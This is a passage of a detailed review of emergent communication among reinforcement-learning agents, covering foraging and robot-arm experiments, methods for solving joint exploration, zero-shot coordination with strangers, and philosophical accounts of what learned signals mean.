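To test for displacement, the researchers trained three agents on the order game. The agents succeeded 97.5% of the time with each other and 96.2% with copies of themselves. The researchers then used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, to predict from an agent's messages when and where an item had appeared. There were six possible times, four vertical positions and five horizontal ones, so guessing would be right about 17%, 25% and 20% of the time if all were equally common. The classifiers did better than chance on all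 three, and also on the scores and positions of items in the score game.

These results show that the messages were related to past events, but not that the partner used that information. An agent's moves and messages come from the same internal memory, and Lowe and colleagues found that sharing network layers between the two can make messages informative even when no agent can benefit from them. Training with scrambled messages would have been a useful control.

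The classifiers were more accurate when they received each symbol's embedding, the list of numbers an agent has learned to associate with it, instead of the symbol's integer. The researchers take this as a sign that embeddings carry more meaningful information. But the symbol determines the embedding, so embeddings can't add any information about the items. A linear classifier has trouble with integers because it has to treat 3 as three times as much as 1. Comparing embeddings with one-hot encodings would have been fairer.

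The agents' success is better evidence of displacement. Neither agent saw both items appear, so information about the past must have passed between them. The symbols probably carried it, but the agents' movements may have helped. Because messages get through only between adjacent squares, an agent can tell when its partner is next to it without seeing it. If agents whose item appeared late tend to go and find their partner, their arrival is a clue to the order. The paper reports no version of the order game without messages.

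An agent with a memory could also pass this test using a lookup code. One symbol could mean "my item appeared early" and another "my item appeared late", and both would refer to the past. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reviews earlier work which likewise found that references to time depend on how the agents are built as well as on the task.

The agents' learned behavior was closely tied to the grid they had trained on. In the order game, a single obstacle in the middle reduced success from 97.1% to 27.5%, and enlarging the grid to seven by seven reduced it to 17.9%. In the score game, success was 52.8% with an obstacle and 64.3% on the larger grid. These tests don't show whether the agents failed because they couldn't find their way or because their messages no longer fitted the situation.

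### Dialects in a ring of fifteen agents

To test for cultural transmission, the researchers arranged 15 agents in a ring. Each agent trained on the score game either with just its two neighbours or with its neighbours and copies of itself. The researchers then tested agents with partners from all around the ring, up to seven places away.

When the agents had also trained with copies of themselves, message similarity and success both fell gradually with distance. This resembles a chain of human dialects, in which people understand speakers from neighbouring villages better than speakers from distant ones. The agents could still communicate to some extent with partners they had never trained with.

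Without self-play, there was no such pattern, and an agent's messages could resemble a distant agent's more than its neighbour's. We would expect this from the argument about common listeners. Agent 2 has to understand agents 1 and 3, so those two need to speak alike, but neither needs to speak like agent 2. Codes should therefore match best between agents two places apart. With self-play, agent 2 also has to understand itself, which brings its messages into line with its neighbours'.

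The ring shows that similarity spreads through contact, but all 15 agents learned at the same time, so none inherited a finished code. Replacing an agent with a newcomer is a stronger test of transmission. Cogswell and colleagues did this with neural networks, and *GlossoGen* did it with language models. *GlossoGen* replaced one agent at round 15 with a new one that saw varying amounts of the team's past messages and the accompanying events, but not the team's discussions after each round. Newcomers learned some codes better than others. Toquebiau and colleagues found that codes were easier to learn if more of the population used the same symbol for the same scene.

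A newcomer can also learn a lookup code by memorising the list, so transmission doesn't require a code with parts.

The effect of group size depends on how the agents train. When every agent trained with every other, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that message similarity rose sharply from two agents to three and then levelled off. With self-play, similarity was high at every group size. By contrast, Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Sizes and Connectivities*, found that as groups grew, to as many as several hundred agents, the agents spoke less alike but communicated just as successfully. Limiting them to local contacts produced dialects.

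Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Kim and Oh's agents communicated in only one direction and trained centrally. This is plausible because an agent that only listens can learn several dialects without having to speak any of them, so the speakers have less need to agree. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, also found that the training method matters. They divided their population in a way that explicitly promoted mutual intelligibility, and the agents then spoke alike and could communicate with partners they had never met.

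### Do similar situations get similar messages?

The foraging study measures compositionality by topographic similarity:

topsim = Spearman correlation of δ_M(mᵢ, mⱼ) and δ_S(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Here δ_M is the distance between two messages and δ_S is the distance between the two situations they describe, which the researchers define by the items' scores and positions. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the result is 1 if pairs of situations that differ more always have messages that differ more. In the four-room building, the 8 compositional codes score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5.

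Topographic similarity is less reliable when situations differ by degree, as scores do. Suppose an agent sends one symbol for each quarter of the range of scores. This code is a lookup table with four entries, and its symbols have no parts. Yet its topographic similarity is about 0.69 if only the score counts as meaning, because scores in the same quarter are close together and get the same symbol.

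Three agents trained in changing pairs scored 0.31. This isn't directly comparable with 0.69, because the researchers' measure also includes positions, but it shows that a positive score proves little. Without self-play, topographic similarity rose with group size up to about six agents. With self-play, it rose up to 12 to 15 agents, but the highest score overall came from a group of two. The researchers warn that agents in such a small group may have fitted their code to one partner.

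They also varied the number of symbols. Topographic similarity was 0.31 with 4 symbols, 0.35 with 8, 0.31 with 16 and 0.25 with 32. They call the last result a notable decline, but with 4 symbols the standard deviation was 0.11, so the difference may be due to chance. Even the smallest vocabulary wasn't very restrictive, because four symbols over five steps make 1,024 different strings and an agent needs only a rough description of one item.

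A better test would hold out certain combinations of score and position from training, as other researchers did with colours and shapes. The foraging agents did face scores they hadn't seen in training, but these lay between familiar ones, so an agent trained on 5 and 10 could treat an 8 much like a 10 without combining any parts. Held-out combinations are also preferable because Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, found that topographic similarity didn't predict how well agents generalised. The evidence for compositionality here is therefore weak, and Kottur and colleagues had already shown that agents can succeed fully without it.

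### When agents can see each other but not speak

In the default games, the researchers made agents invisible to each other so that they would have to use symbols. They also trained groups of three on the score game without messages. In some of these groups, agents could see their partners, but only as occupied squares and only within one square in any direction. In the others, they could not see their partners at all.

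For the test, the researchers used only episodes in which both items had high scores, between 160 and 240. An agent that sees a very high or very low score can guess which item to pick without help. When both scores are high, each agent's score suggests that its own item is better, so the agents have to resolve the disagreement.

| Can agents see each other? | Can they send messages? | Success | Average length of successful episodes |
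|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 85% | about 6 steps |
| Yes | No | 60% | about 6 steps |
| No | No | 40% | about 5 steps |

Messages more than doubled the success rate of agents that couldn't see each other. This is good evidence that the agents used the messages, because it compares separate training runs with and without a channel.

Agents without messages succeeded 40% of the time when they couldn't see each other and 60% when they could. Nothing else had changed, so they must have learned to use each other's positions. But the increase doesn't show that they exchanged information about the scores, because both agents have to pick up the same item at the same moment, which is easier when each can see where the other is. The researchers suggest that the agents that couldn't see each other did so badly because they couldn't coordinate the pickup.

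Suppose one agent leads and the other follows. The leader goes to its own item if the score is above 125 and to the other item otherwise. Over the full range of scores, the leader chooses correctly 75% of the time, and the follower only has to join it. When both scores are high, however, the leader always chooses its own item, which is the better one half the time, so the agents could get 50% in this test just by staying together. They could gain the other 10 points if the leader were slightly more willing to leave an item worth 165 than one worth 235, without learning anything about the follower's score.

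Following a leader would still be implicit communication, but in Smit's terms the leader's position could be just a cue, because the leader would go to the item anyway.

The agents with a way to communicate took about one step longer. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that they needed the time to send their signals, but they may also have waited to see where their partner was going, or changed direction to follow it. The researchers didn't test whether the agents moved in order to inform each other, which would take an experiment like the one suggested for the pursuers.

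The experiment also can't show whether agents prefer to speak or to signal by moving when they can do both, because no group had both visible partners and messages. The results of 85% and 60% show only which method worked better on its own. Agents with both methods might rely on symbols, because sending one doesn't use up a move, while a detour reduces the bonus for speed. But movements are informative before any symbol has a meaning, so agents might learn to rely on watching each other first. An experimenter could test this by training agents with both methods, then scrambling the messages in some tests and showing false partner positions in others, to see which lowered performance more.

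Experiments with people have let them communicate through both signals and actions. In *Actions speak louder than words in socially foraging human groups* (2011), groups searched for food sources more successfully when they could communicate, and gestures appeared to matter more than speech. Galantucci (2005) had pairs of people in separate places play a video game without being able to write familiar symbols to each other. They invented signs and also coordinated silently through their movements in the game, and their communication systems combined the two.

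## Two robot arms, two bits, and a code that learning fails to find

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents learned to speak and listen from reward alone, but training took up to two billion steps. Many agents trained this way never use their communication channel. Sending informative messages helps only if the partner listens, and listening helps only if the messages are informative, so both agents have to happen to try the right behaviour at the same time. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem.

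A slight accidental pattern in the messages is often not enough to start the learning. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain that if the listener has one clearly best policy without messages, it should go on ignoring messages that are only weakly informative.

In the two-room game with the goal on the left 90% of the time, suppose A sends y 60% of the time when the goal is on the right and 40% when it is on the left. After y, the chance that the goal is on the right rises from 10% to 14%, so B should still go left. If A makes mistakes equally often in both cases, B should follow y only once A is right more than 90% of the time. Until then, A gets no extra reward for sending clearer messages. Many training methods also reward agents for varying their choices so that they explore, which keeps the speaker's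 messages close to random.

### Rewarding agents for signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues' remedy is to make each agent start using the channel before its partner does. They give each one an extra loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. The speaker's loss is based on the mutual information between its message m and its history x of observations and actions:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

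H is entropy, so this is high when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often overall but chooses predictably in any given situation. Maximising it directly led to poor codes. The researchers suspect that this is because the best speakers by this measure make completely fixed choices, where the gradient becomes infinite, and because training can't move gradually from one nearly fixed code to another. They therefore ask for a moderate amount of randomness:

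L_signal = −λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

Here λ sets the balance between the two parts, and H_target is usually about half the maximum entropy. With four symbols, the maximum is 2 bits and the target would be 1 bit, the entropy of a speaker that always chooses between two symbols with equal probability.

The listener's loss compares what it does with what it would do on average if it didn't know the messages:

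L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

The history x′ is x without the messages, and π̄ is a learned estimate of the listener's average behaviour. Suppose two messages are equally common, and the listener goes left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Its average probability of going left is 0.5, so either message shifts each of its two action probabilities by 0.4, and the loss is −0.8. A listener that reacts identically to every symbol has a loss of 0, so this loss avoids the problem with comparing a message to an input of zeros.

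Neither loss favours a code that helps with the task. A listener can lower its loss by turning the wrong way whenever it receives a certain symbol, and Eccles and colleagues expect most policies that do well on these losses to earn little reward. The losses only encourage the agents to use the channel, so the task's reward has to shape the code.

In the simpler test, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum. Without a message, it can be right one time in ten. The other test, Treasure Hunt, is a gridworld with corridors along the top and bottom. Four tunnels lead down from the top corridor and stop just short of the bottom one, and treasure lies at the end of one of them. An agent called the finder moves along the bottom corridor, where it can see the treasure but never reach it. The collector, in the top corridor,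 has to search the tunnels for the treasure, and new treasure appears whenever it picks some up. Each agent sees only the five-by-five block around itself. The agents can send one of five symbols per step.

| Extra losses | Digit sums: runs with a useful code | Treasure Hunt: runs with a useful code | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
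| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. In Treasure Hunt, a code counts as useful if the pair earns more than 13, the most that any pair earned without a channel.

The digit task also gives direct evidence that joint exploration was the obstacle. During training, the researchers calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. With no extra loss, both figures stayed low. With only the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With only the signalling loss, the listener's rose first.

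A reward for influencing the listener, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, produced no useful codes in the digit task. If the listener's policy is fixed, the symbol that influences it most is the same whichever digit the speaker sees, so the speaker can earn this reward by sending that symbol every time.

In Treasure Hunt, the extra losses made agents much more likely to find some code, but the codes were often incomplete. In the pair with the median reward, the finder went to the rightmost of the four tunnels and reported only on that one. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was there 75% of the time. To test whether the collector listened, Eccles and colleagues replaced the finder's messages with that symbol from step 100 onwards. The collector then got near the end of that tunnel after 36 steps on average, instead of 101. So the agents did communicate, but the researchers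 say that the extra losses do not completely solve the joint exploration problem.

### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, take the speaker's half of the problem away from reward altogether. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that tries to restore the original. Each agent turns its view o of the world into a list of 128 numbers, φ(o). An encoder squeezes this list into a ten-bit message, and a decoder produces a reconstruction, φ̂(o), from the message alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

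L = ‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

The sender's messages come to depend on what it sees even if no one listens, so they are grounded by construction. Only the listener has to learn from reward. The code is still arbitrary because each agent trains its own autoencoder, so two agents can use different messages for the same view.

Lin and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, two agents each see a photograph and must name the category of the other's picture. In another, two agents with a three-by-three view must open a red door and then a blue one on the opposite side of a ten-by-ten grid. In the third, FindGoal, three agents search a larger grid for the same goal square, so one that finds it can help the others.

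| Training | Pictures (reward) | Doors (reward) | FindGoal (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Speaker learns from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| The same, with Eccles and colleagues' losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Speaker learns by autoencoding | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Ten bits per step were enough for these results. When agents instead sent each other the whole last hidden layer of their policy network as continuous numbers, they did no better on any of the three tasks.

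More surprisingly, when Lin and colleagues also trained the speaker on reward, by adding a message policy on top of the autoencoder, performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in FindGoal. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two kinds of training helped. They suspect the joint exploration problem had returned. But a speaker that never learns from reward can't learn which parts of its view matter, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents send what they see indiscriminately.

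A later method is meant to make messages describe the shared situation instead of one agent's view. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, train each agent so that messages sent at about the same time in the same episode are alike, and messages from different episodes are not. In a version of FindGoal made harder by shrinking the view to three by three, their agents reached the goal faster than agents with autoencoders. When the sender could see the goal, a classifier could use its message to identify the goal's region, out of five, with 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for autoencoder messages and 20% for guessing. In this method, too, reward trains the listener but not the messages, and adding it to the speaker's training generally made performance worse.

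### The same two bits for every sender

A learned code may fall short because the channel is too narrow or because training didn't find a better code. To separate these explanations, *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compares learned codes with a hand-written one that uses the same number of symbols. Chauhan and Bera say that an earlier gridworld comparison gave the learned sender one bit per step and the hand-designed sender a vector of continuous numbers, so the learned sender's channel could simply have been too narrow.

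The three tasks run in a physics simulator. In each, one agent knows a fact with four equally likely values, such as where a target is, and the other has to act on it. At every decision, 40 times a second, the sender picks one of four symbols, which is 2 bits, so a single symbol can identify the fact. The hand-written code assigns one symbol to each value, and only the receiver has to learn how to respond. With the learned code, the sender has to learn too. The main learned sender is trained with a version of Foerster and colleagues' method, which passes the error signal back through the channel, and its messages come from a learned set of four.

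The tasks differ in how strongly the agents' bodies are linked:

- In the task with no link, a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle can't sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away.
- In the partly linked task, two robot arms hold a bar by friction alone and have to lift it and carry it to a target that only one of them knows. The other arm can't see the bar or its partner's hand. It has only a clock and readings from its own body.
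- In the rigidly linked task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, and again only one knows where to take it.

The table gives average success over 25 runs. The last column is for a channel with no limit on bits.

| Link between the bodies | Silence | Learned code | Hand-written code | Unlimited channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Partial | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
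| Rigid | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With rigid links, the humanoids do as well without messages as with any channel. Chauhan and Bera think this is because the uninformed humanoid can feel through its own joints where its partner is going, so a message would add nothing. This would be implicit communication. But the success rates also fit the possibility that the informed humanoid just pulls the box, and its partner with it, towards the target, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's particles pushed their partners.

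With no link, the vehicle depends on the drone's messages. The success rate of 0.000 without messages makes them look slightly more valuable than they are, because the vehicle trained without them learned to stand still. Chauhan and Bera wrote a simple program that drives to one sector without any message, since there isn't enough time to reach a second, and it succeeds 24.2% of the time. The learned code still succeeds far more often.

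The two senders perform differently only in the partly linked task. The hand-written code beats silence by 0.441, while the learned code beats it by 0.068, which could easily be chance. The 95% upper bound on the learned code's advantage over silence is 0.202. The averages don't show that the learned runs and the silent runs each fall into two clusters, one low and one high. With the learned channel, only a few more runs land in the high cluster.

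Silent arms succeed 49% of the time. They would succeed only about a quarter of the time if they always went to the same target, which shows that the link helps. The informed arm can probably drag the bar along while its partner holds on. This may partly explain why the learned code fails here and not with the drone. A pair that can often succeed without messages has less to gain from a weak code, as in the 90–10 version of the two-room game. But the arms also have a harder physical job than the vehicle, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

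This matters for Chauhan and Bera's broader conclusion that physical links determine how useful a channel is. Their three tasks differ in bodies, goals and difficulty as well as in how the agents are linked. A cleaner comparison would use only the arm task, with and without a view of the bar and the partner's hand. An arm that sees the bar can follow it, so it should need messages less. One simulator setting restores this view, but Chauhan and Bera haven't run the task that way, so they haven't measured the effect of withholding it.

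### Starting from a trained listener

The hand-written code reaches 0.936 with two bits, so the channel's capacity doesn't explain why the learned code reaches only 0.562. That leaves three explanations. The learned sender's network might be unable to produce a good code, training might find one and then lose it, or training might never find one.

To decide between them, Chauhan and Bera took pairs that had trained with the hand-written code, removed that code, and had the sender learn its own. These receivers already acted on symbols, but the senders had never chosen one. Average success was 0.857, compared with 0.562 for pairs that started from nothing. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 7 stayed the same and 2 got worse. The hand-written code still scored 0.079 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

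If these pairs succeed because of their messages, the network can produce a good code and the code survives further training, so the difficulty is in discovering it. We would expect this from the joint exploration problem, since a speaker with a competent listener finds out at once which symbols work.

But along with a listener, the warm-started pairs inherited two arms that could already lift and carry the bar. They also had 30 million steps of training in total, while the others had 15 million. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that these advantages inflate the improvement of 0.295. They argue that the elimination holds anyway, because it depends only on the warm-started pairs having a working code. The pairs probably do have one, but skilled arms with extra practice might also do better in silence. Chauhan and Bera report no run in which silent pairs start from the same trained networks and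 get the same additional 15 million steps. If such pairs stayed near 0.494, the messages would have to account for the warm-started pairs' higher score.

The results also leave open the possibility that learning can find the code. Foerster and colleagues' simpler method, in which the sender learns from reward alone, reached 0.691 in the partly linked task, clearly better than silence but 0.245 below the hand-written code. More training might also help. In the task with no link, a learned channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 after 13 million steps, and none of the pairs that started from scratch trained for more than 15 million.

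All the learners use algorithms from one family, proximal policy optimisation. Chauhan and Bera also tried a central critic, which had helped the speaker and listener in Lowe, Wu and colleagues' work, but it didn't help here. With it, the learned code averaged 0.531 in 11 runs, 0.447 below the hand-written code trained the same way.

The most useful missing test is to try the two remedies designed for this problem on the arms, where they might make a difference. Chauhan and Bera reran both remedies, Eccles and colleagues' losses and Lin and colleagues' autoencoder, with two bits, but only in the task with no link. Both scored 0.931, slightly below the 0.983 of the main learned code. Ordinary learning already succeeds in that task, so there was no failure for either remedy to fix.

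### How a full description can waste bits

An autoencoder would at least give the arms' sender something consistent to send. But with only two bits, it might send the wrong thing.

Suppose A in the two-room game also sees a lamp that is bright or dim at random and has nothing to do with the goal. A's view contains two numbers, −1 or +1 for the room and −3 or +3 for the lamp. A can send one bit. If the bit encodes the room, the decoder's best output for the lamp is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9. If it encodes the lamp, the error is 1. An autoencoder will therefore encode the lamp, and B will choose the right room half the time. With two bits, A can send both facts and B always succeeds, but half the channel carries information that B can't use.

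Chauhan and Bera prove a general version of this. In their theorem, H is everything the sender has observed, M is the message, and Ψ is a summary that keeps only what bears on the receiver's situation and on how much each response would be worth. U is any randomness that the agents share. Wherever the limit on bits makes a difference, an optimal code satisfies

I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0

In words, once you know Ψ, the message contains nothing more about what the sender saw. In the example, Ψ is just the room. The proof takes a code that breaks this rule and replaces each message with one drawn at random from the messages the sender uses for the same Ψ. The receiver does as well as before, but the messages carry less information, so the original code wasn't the best use of the channel.

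They calculated exact values for a small artificial problem to see how large the waste can be. The best code earned 1.0 and silence about 0.80, so communication was worth 0.20. The code that best reconstructed the sender's observation earned 0.906, which wastes 47% of that value, though the percentage depends on the problem they chose. With the drone and the vehicle, the autoencoder's 0.931 suggests that the waste was small, perhaps because the goal's location accounts for much of what varies in the drone's view.

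The theorem also predicts that a good code follows what the vehicle needs to do and not just what the drone sees. Chauhan and Bera tested this by predicting various facts from the drone's current symbol. Compared with always guessing the most common answer, these predictions were 17.6 percentage points better for the goal's sector and 16.7 points better for the direction the vehicle had to steer. Naming a place and giving an instruction can differ here, unlike in Kajić and colleagues' gridworld, because the vehicle moves while the messages keep coming. The code was a mixture of both, which is compatible with the theorem but doesn't strongly support it, because Chauhan and Bera had expected the code to follow the steering and not the sector.

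### Codes that strangers cannot read

Chauhan and Bera used the same task to test whether separate training runs arrive at the same code. They paired every drone from the 25 runs with every vehicle. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time. Pairs from different runs succeeded 14.4% of the time, which is worse than if the vehicle had ignored the messages and driven to a random sector.

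Chauhan and Bera tested whether the drones' codes differed only in their labels, like the two perfect conventions in the two-room game. If so, the right relabelling of the four symbols would make strangers as successful as partners. The best relabelling they could construct for each pair closed only 17% of the gap between strangers and partners, raising strangers' success to about 29%. Even a deliberately scrambled relabelling closed 9%. Allowing for uncertainty, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best relabelling.

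So these codes differ in more than the choice of symbols. A single symbol carries fairly little information about the sector, yet the pairs almost always succeed, so the information may be spread over several messages or depend on where the vehicle is. Two drones could then convey the same sector in quite different ways, as when one speaker names a place and another gives turn-by-turn directions.

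This result seems to contradict another of Chauhan and Bera's theorems, which states that, under certain conditions, all optimal codes are relabellings of one another, although the relabelling may change with what both agents currently know. Changing the relabelling with the situation did slightly worse than using one throughout. The researchers blame a lack of data, because two of the four situations they distinguished hardly ever occurred. A simpler explanation is that the theorem may not apply here, because it assumes a channel with too little capacity for the best possible result, and two bits per decision are enough for 99.9% success. When a channel has more capacity than it needs, many different codes can be equally good.

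Other methods have the same problem. Lo and colleagues measured how similar the messages of agents on the same team were when the agents had the same view. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score in FindGoal was 0.92 for their own method, 0.85 for autoencoders and 0.49 for agents trained with a listening loss. But agreement within a team didn't carry over to other teams. In groups that mixed agents from two runs of the same method, the search took an average of 469 to 492 steps, depending on the method, close to the limit of 512. Lo and colleagues' method did only slightly better than the others.

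### Giving strangers a reason to agree

When symbols take no energy to send, nothing in the task favours one labelling over another. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removes this symmetry by making signals differ in the energy they use and making some meanings come up more often than others. In its game, a robot moves to a square on a grid, and an agent watching through a camera has to use the robot's final position to work out which goal it is communicating.

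Suppose one goal comes up 70% of the time and another 30%, and the robot can signal with a move of one step or a move of three. Using the short move for the common goal takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 steps on average, while the reverse code takes 2.4. If both robots look for the code with the fewest steps on average, they will choose the same one even if they have never interacted.

This works only if training finds the code that uses the least energy, and Skyrms showed that a worse code can survive once both sides have settled on it. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), penalizing energy use made agents only slightly more successful with partners they hadn't trained with when some actions used the same amount of energy. Separate training runs break such ties differently. Bullard and colleagues deal with ties by comparing the codes from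 several runs, working out which actions are interchangeable, and training new agents not to rely on differences between those actions. In their small game, this worked as well as specifying the interchangeable actions in advance.

Another approach is to stop agents from settling on a fixed code. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) reports that agents trained on a randomised channel understood strangers better.

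Signals that resemble what they stand for can do much more. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) replaced symbols with drawings made of straight strokes. The sender sees a picture, such as a handwritten digit, and draws something. The receiver has to pick a different picture of the same digit from a set of ten. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and tested senders from one group with receivers from another.

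| Agents per group | Digits: success with strangers | Photographs: success with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training with itself) | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 64 | – | 46.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | – |

Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Kim stopped training when success within the group reached 95% for digits and 60% for photographs, so agents in the largest groups understood strangers almost as well as each other for digits, and somewhat less well for photographs.

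Agents that communicated by drawing but trained only with themselves did little better than chance with strangers. In larger groups, the drawings became more like simple sketches of the picture, though they still look very abstract to people. Strangers better understood agents whose drawings looked more like such sketches. When many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, success with strangers rose much more slowly, perhaps because the group could adapt to that one agent's habits.

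Kim does not compare these groups with groups of the same sizes that use symbols. Size alone may not help groups that use symbols, because even a large group has no reason to prefer one labelling over another. With drawings, the picture itself gives separate groups something in common to copy. Kim's agents also had an easier learning problem than the robot arms, because the receiver's error signal passed back through the drawing to the sender. Kim's results therefore show how separately trained agents can arrive at compatible signals, but not how agents that learn only from reward could discover them.

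## Whether the signals mean anything

A code that strangers can't read may still mean something to the agents that use it. Whether it does depends partly on what meaning is, and there are at least four accounts of that. Three signals from the experiments make good test cases. In Kajić and colleagues' gridworld, a symbol sends the receiver to the upper left room. In Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, one particle looks at the landmark where another particle should go. In Grupen and colleagues' experiment, a pursuer's position may help a teammate find the gap in the circle.

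### Convention and information

Lewis bases his account on convention. North Americans drive on the right, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This benefits everyone, but driving on the left would work equally well. Words are similar, so for Lewis, a signal can be arbitrary and still have a meaning.

*Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) turns Lewis's 1975 account of convention into a definition of what it takes for a sentence to mean something in a population. People who utter the sentence must ordinarily believe it, and people who hear it must ordinarily come to believe it. Both groups must also believe that people use the sentence this way, and expecting this to continue must give them a reason to do the same. The gridworld receiver estimates how much reward each move will bring, but nothing in it corresponds to an expectation about the sender, so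 by this definition the symbols it receives have no meaning.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, holds that a signal carries information if it changes probabilities, and that the players don't need a mental language. Skyrms cites a proof that urn learners in the simplest game, with two equally likely states, reach a signalling system with probability one.

In Skyrms's account, a signal carries information about the receiver's act as well as about the state of the world. Suppose each of eight symbols in the Empty room covers three squares along one shortest route. A symbol then raises the probability of each of its squares from 1/24 to 1/3, which is 3 bits about the state. It also picks out one of eight walks, which is 3 bits about the act. The symbol is as much an instruction as a description, so there may be no further fact about which it is.

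But a signal can carry information without helping the agents succeed. If B in the two-room game always goes to the wrong room, x still carries a full bit about the room. Skyrms answers that the information gets through perfectly only if the receiver acts as it would if it had seen the state itself. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, instead define a second kind of content, called functional content, which a signal has only if a process such as learning or evolution keeps the agents' behaviour stable. This content consists of the states in which the response to the signal leaves both agents better off than they could expect to be without signals.

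A signal's functional content can be false even when its informational content is correct. Suppose A and B have settled on x for "left", but A still explores a little, so the goal is on the right in one of every ten cases where A sends x. The informational content of x is "90% left, 10% right", which is correct whichever side the goal is on. Its functional content is "left", because going left is rewarded only when the goal is there, so x is false when A sends it with the goal on the right.

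Functional content also gives states different weights. Suppose one symbol covers three squares on a gridworld route, which are one, two and three steps from the centre, and each step after the first has a 20% chance of ending the episode. The receiver reaches the goal with probability 1, 0.8 or 0.64, depending on which square holds it, compared with an average of about 0.21 without symbols. Shea and colleagues' formula subtracts 0.21 from each figure and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.24. The nearest square has the largest weight because it contributes most to keeping the code in use, even though the symbol is equally informative about all three.

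When Lowe and colleagues scrambled the messages between their agents, the original messages still carried information about the sender's next action, but they had no functional content because the receiver's actions did not depend on them.

The pointing particle fits this account well if its partner does better by following its gaze, as Mordatch and Abbeel's examples suggest. The pursuer fits worst, because its position also closes off an escape route. In Lewis's model, the state of the world is fixed in advance, and the sender can affect the outcome only by signalling.

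Zubek and colleagues think the emphasis on information has misled researchers. They count 138 uses of "coordination" and 11 of "information" in Lewis's 1969 book, compared with 7 and 358 in the 2010 edition of *Signals*. They argue that this shift made it easy to treat meaning as a list that matches symbols with things. Functional content partly meets this objection because it depends on what the agents achieve together. But Shea and colleagues suggest that both kinds of content may only be "precursors to real semantic properties".

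### Use

Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, proposed that an agent understands language only when it can use language productively to achieve its goals. They were writing about agents that learn an existing language. In their simplest case, a "parent" program speaks the language and helps a "child" program only when the child asks in words. They treated experiments with invented languages as a separate task, so applying their definition to emergent codes goes beyond what they claimed.

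If we do apply it, the gridworld receiver understands its symbols, because it uses them to reach goals it can't see. A symbol also doesn't have to match a human concept. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents choosing between pictures of 500 kinds of thing might need only two symbols, if they compare how bright the two pictures are in some patch. On this account, one of those symbols means something like "the brighter one" because that is how the agents use it.

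Gauthier and Mordatch also say that communication success reduces to task success, which is too strong. A particle that another particle pushes to a landmark succeeds at the task without understanding anything. Their definition is better because it requires the agent to use the language, and success that the agent would have had anyway shouldn't count. By that standard, the gridworld receiver and the particles do use their symbols, but the pursuit experiment leaves the question open.

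The definition also leaves open how much of the world an agent must have access to. Gauthier and Mordatch argue that words alone are not enough. In their example, an agent that knows its surroundings only through text learns that there is a table to its left and puts a box of eggs on it. The eggs break because the table is missing a leg, which nobody mentioned. An agent that could see the table could have noticed the missing leg. The gridworld receiver is similarly limited, since it has only its own location and the symbol as information.

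### Grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad thinks that a computer that only manipulates symbols by their shape has the same problem, because its symbols mean something only to the people who use it.

A reliable tie between a signal and the world isn't enough to solve this problem. The height of the mercury in a thermometer reliably tracks the temperature, but a person has to read it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) quotes a definition by the researcher Tom Ziemke, under which an agent's behaviour and representations should be meaningful to the agent itself, "rather than dependent on an external designer or observer".

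In the gridworld, the connection between symbol and goal doesn't come from an interpreter. The sender looks like a clear failure because its input is a row of 25 numbers and the designers decided which number stands for which square, but their interpretation plays no part once the program is running. If they shuffled the 25 numbers before training, the sender would learn just as well. The receiver would also still reach the goal if everyone forgot what the numbers stood for.

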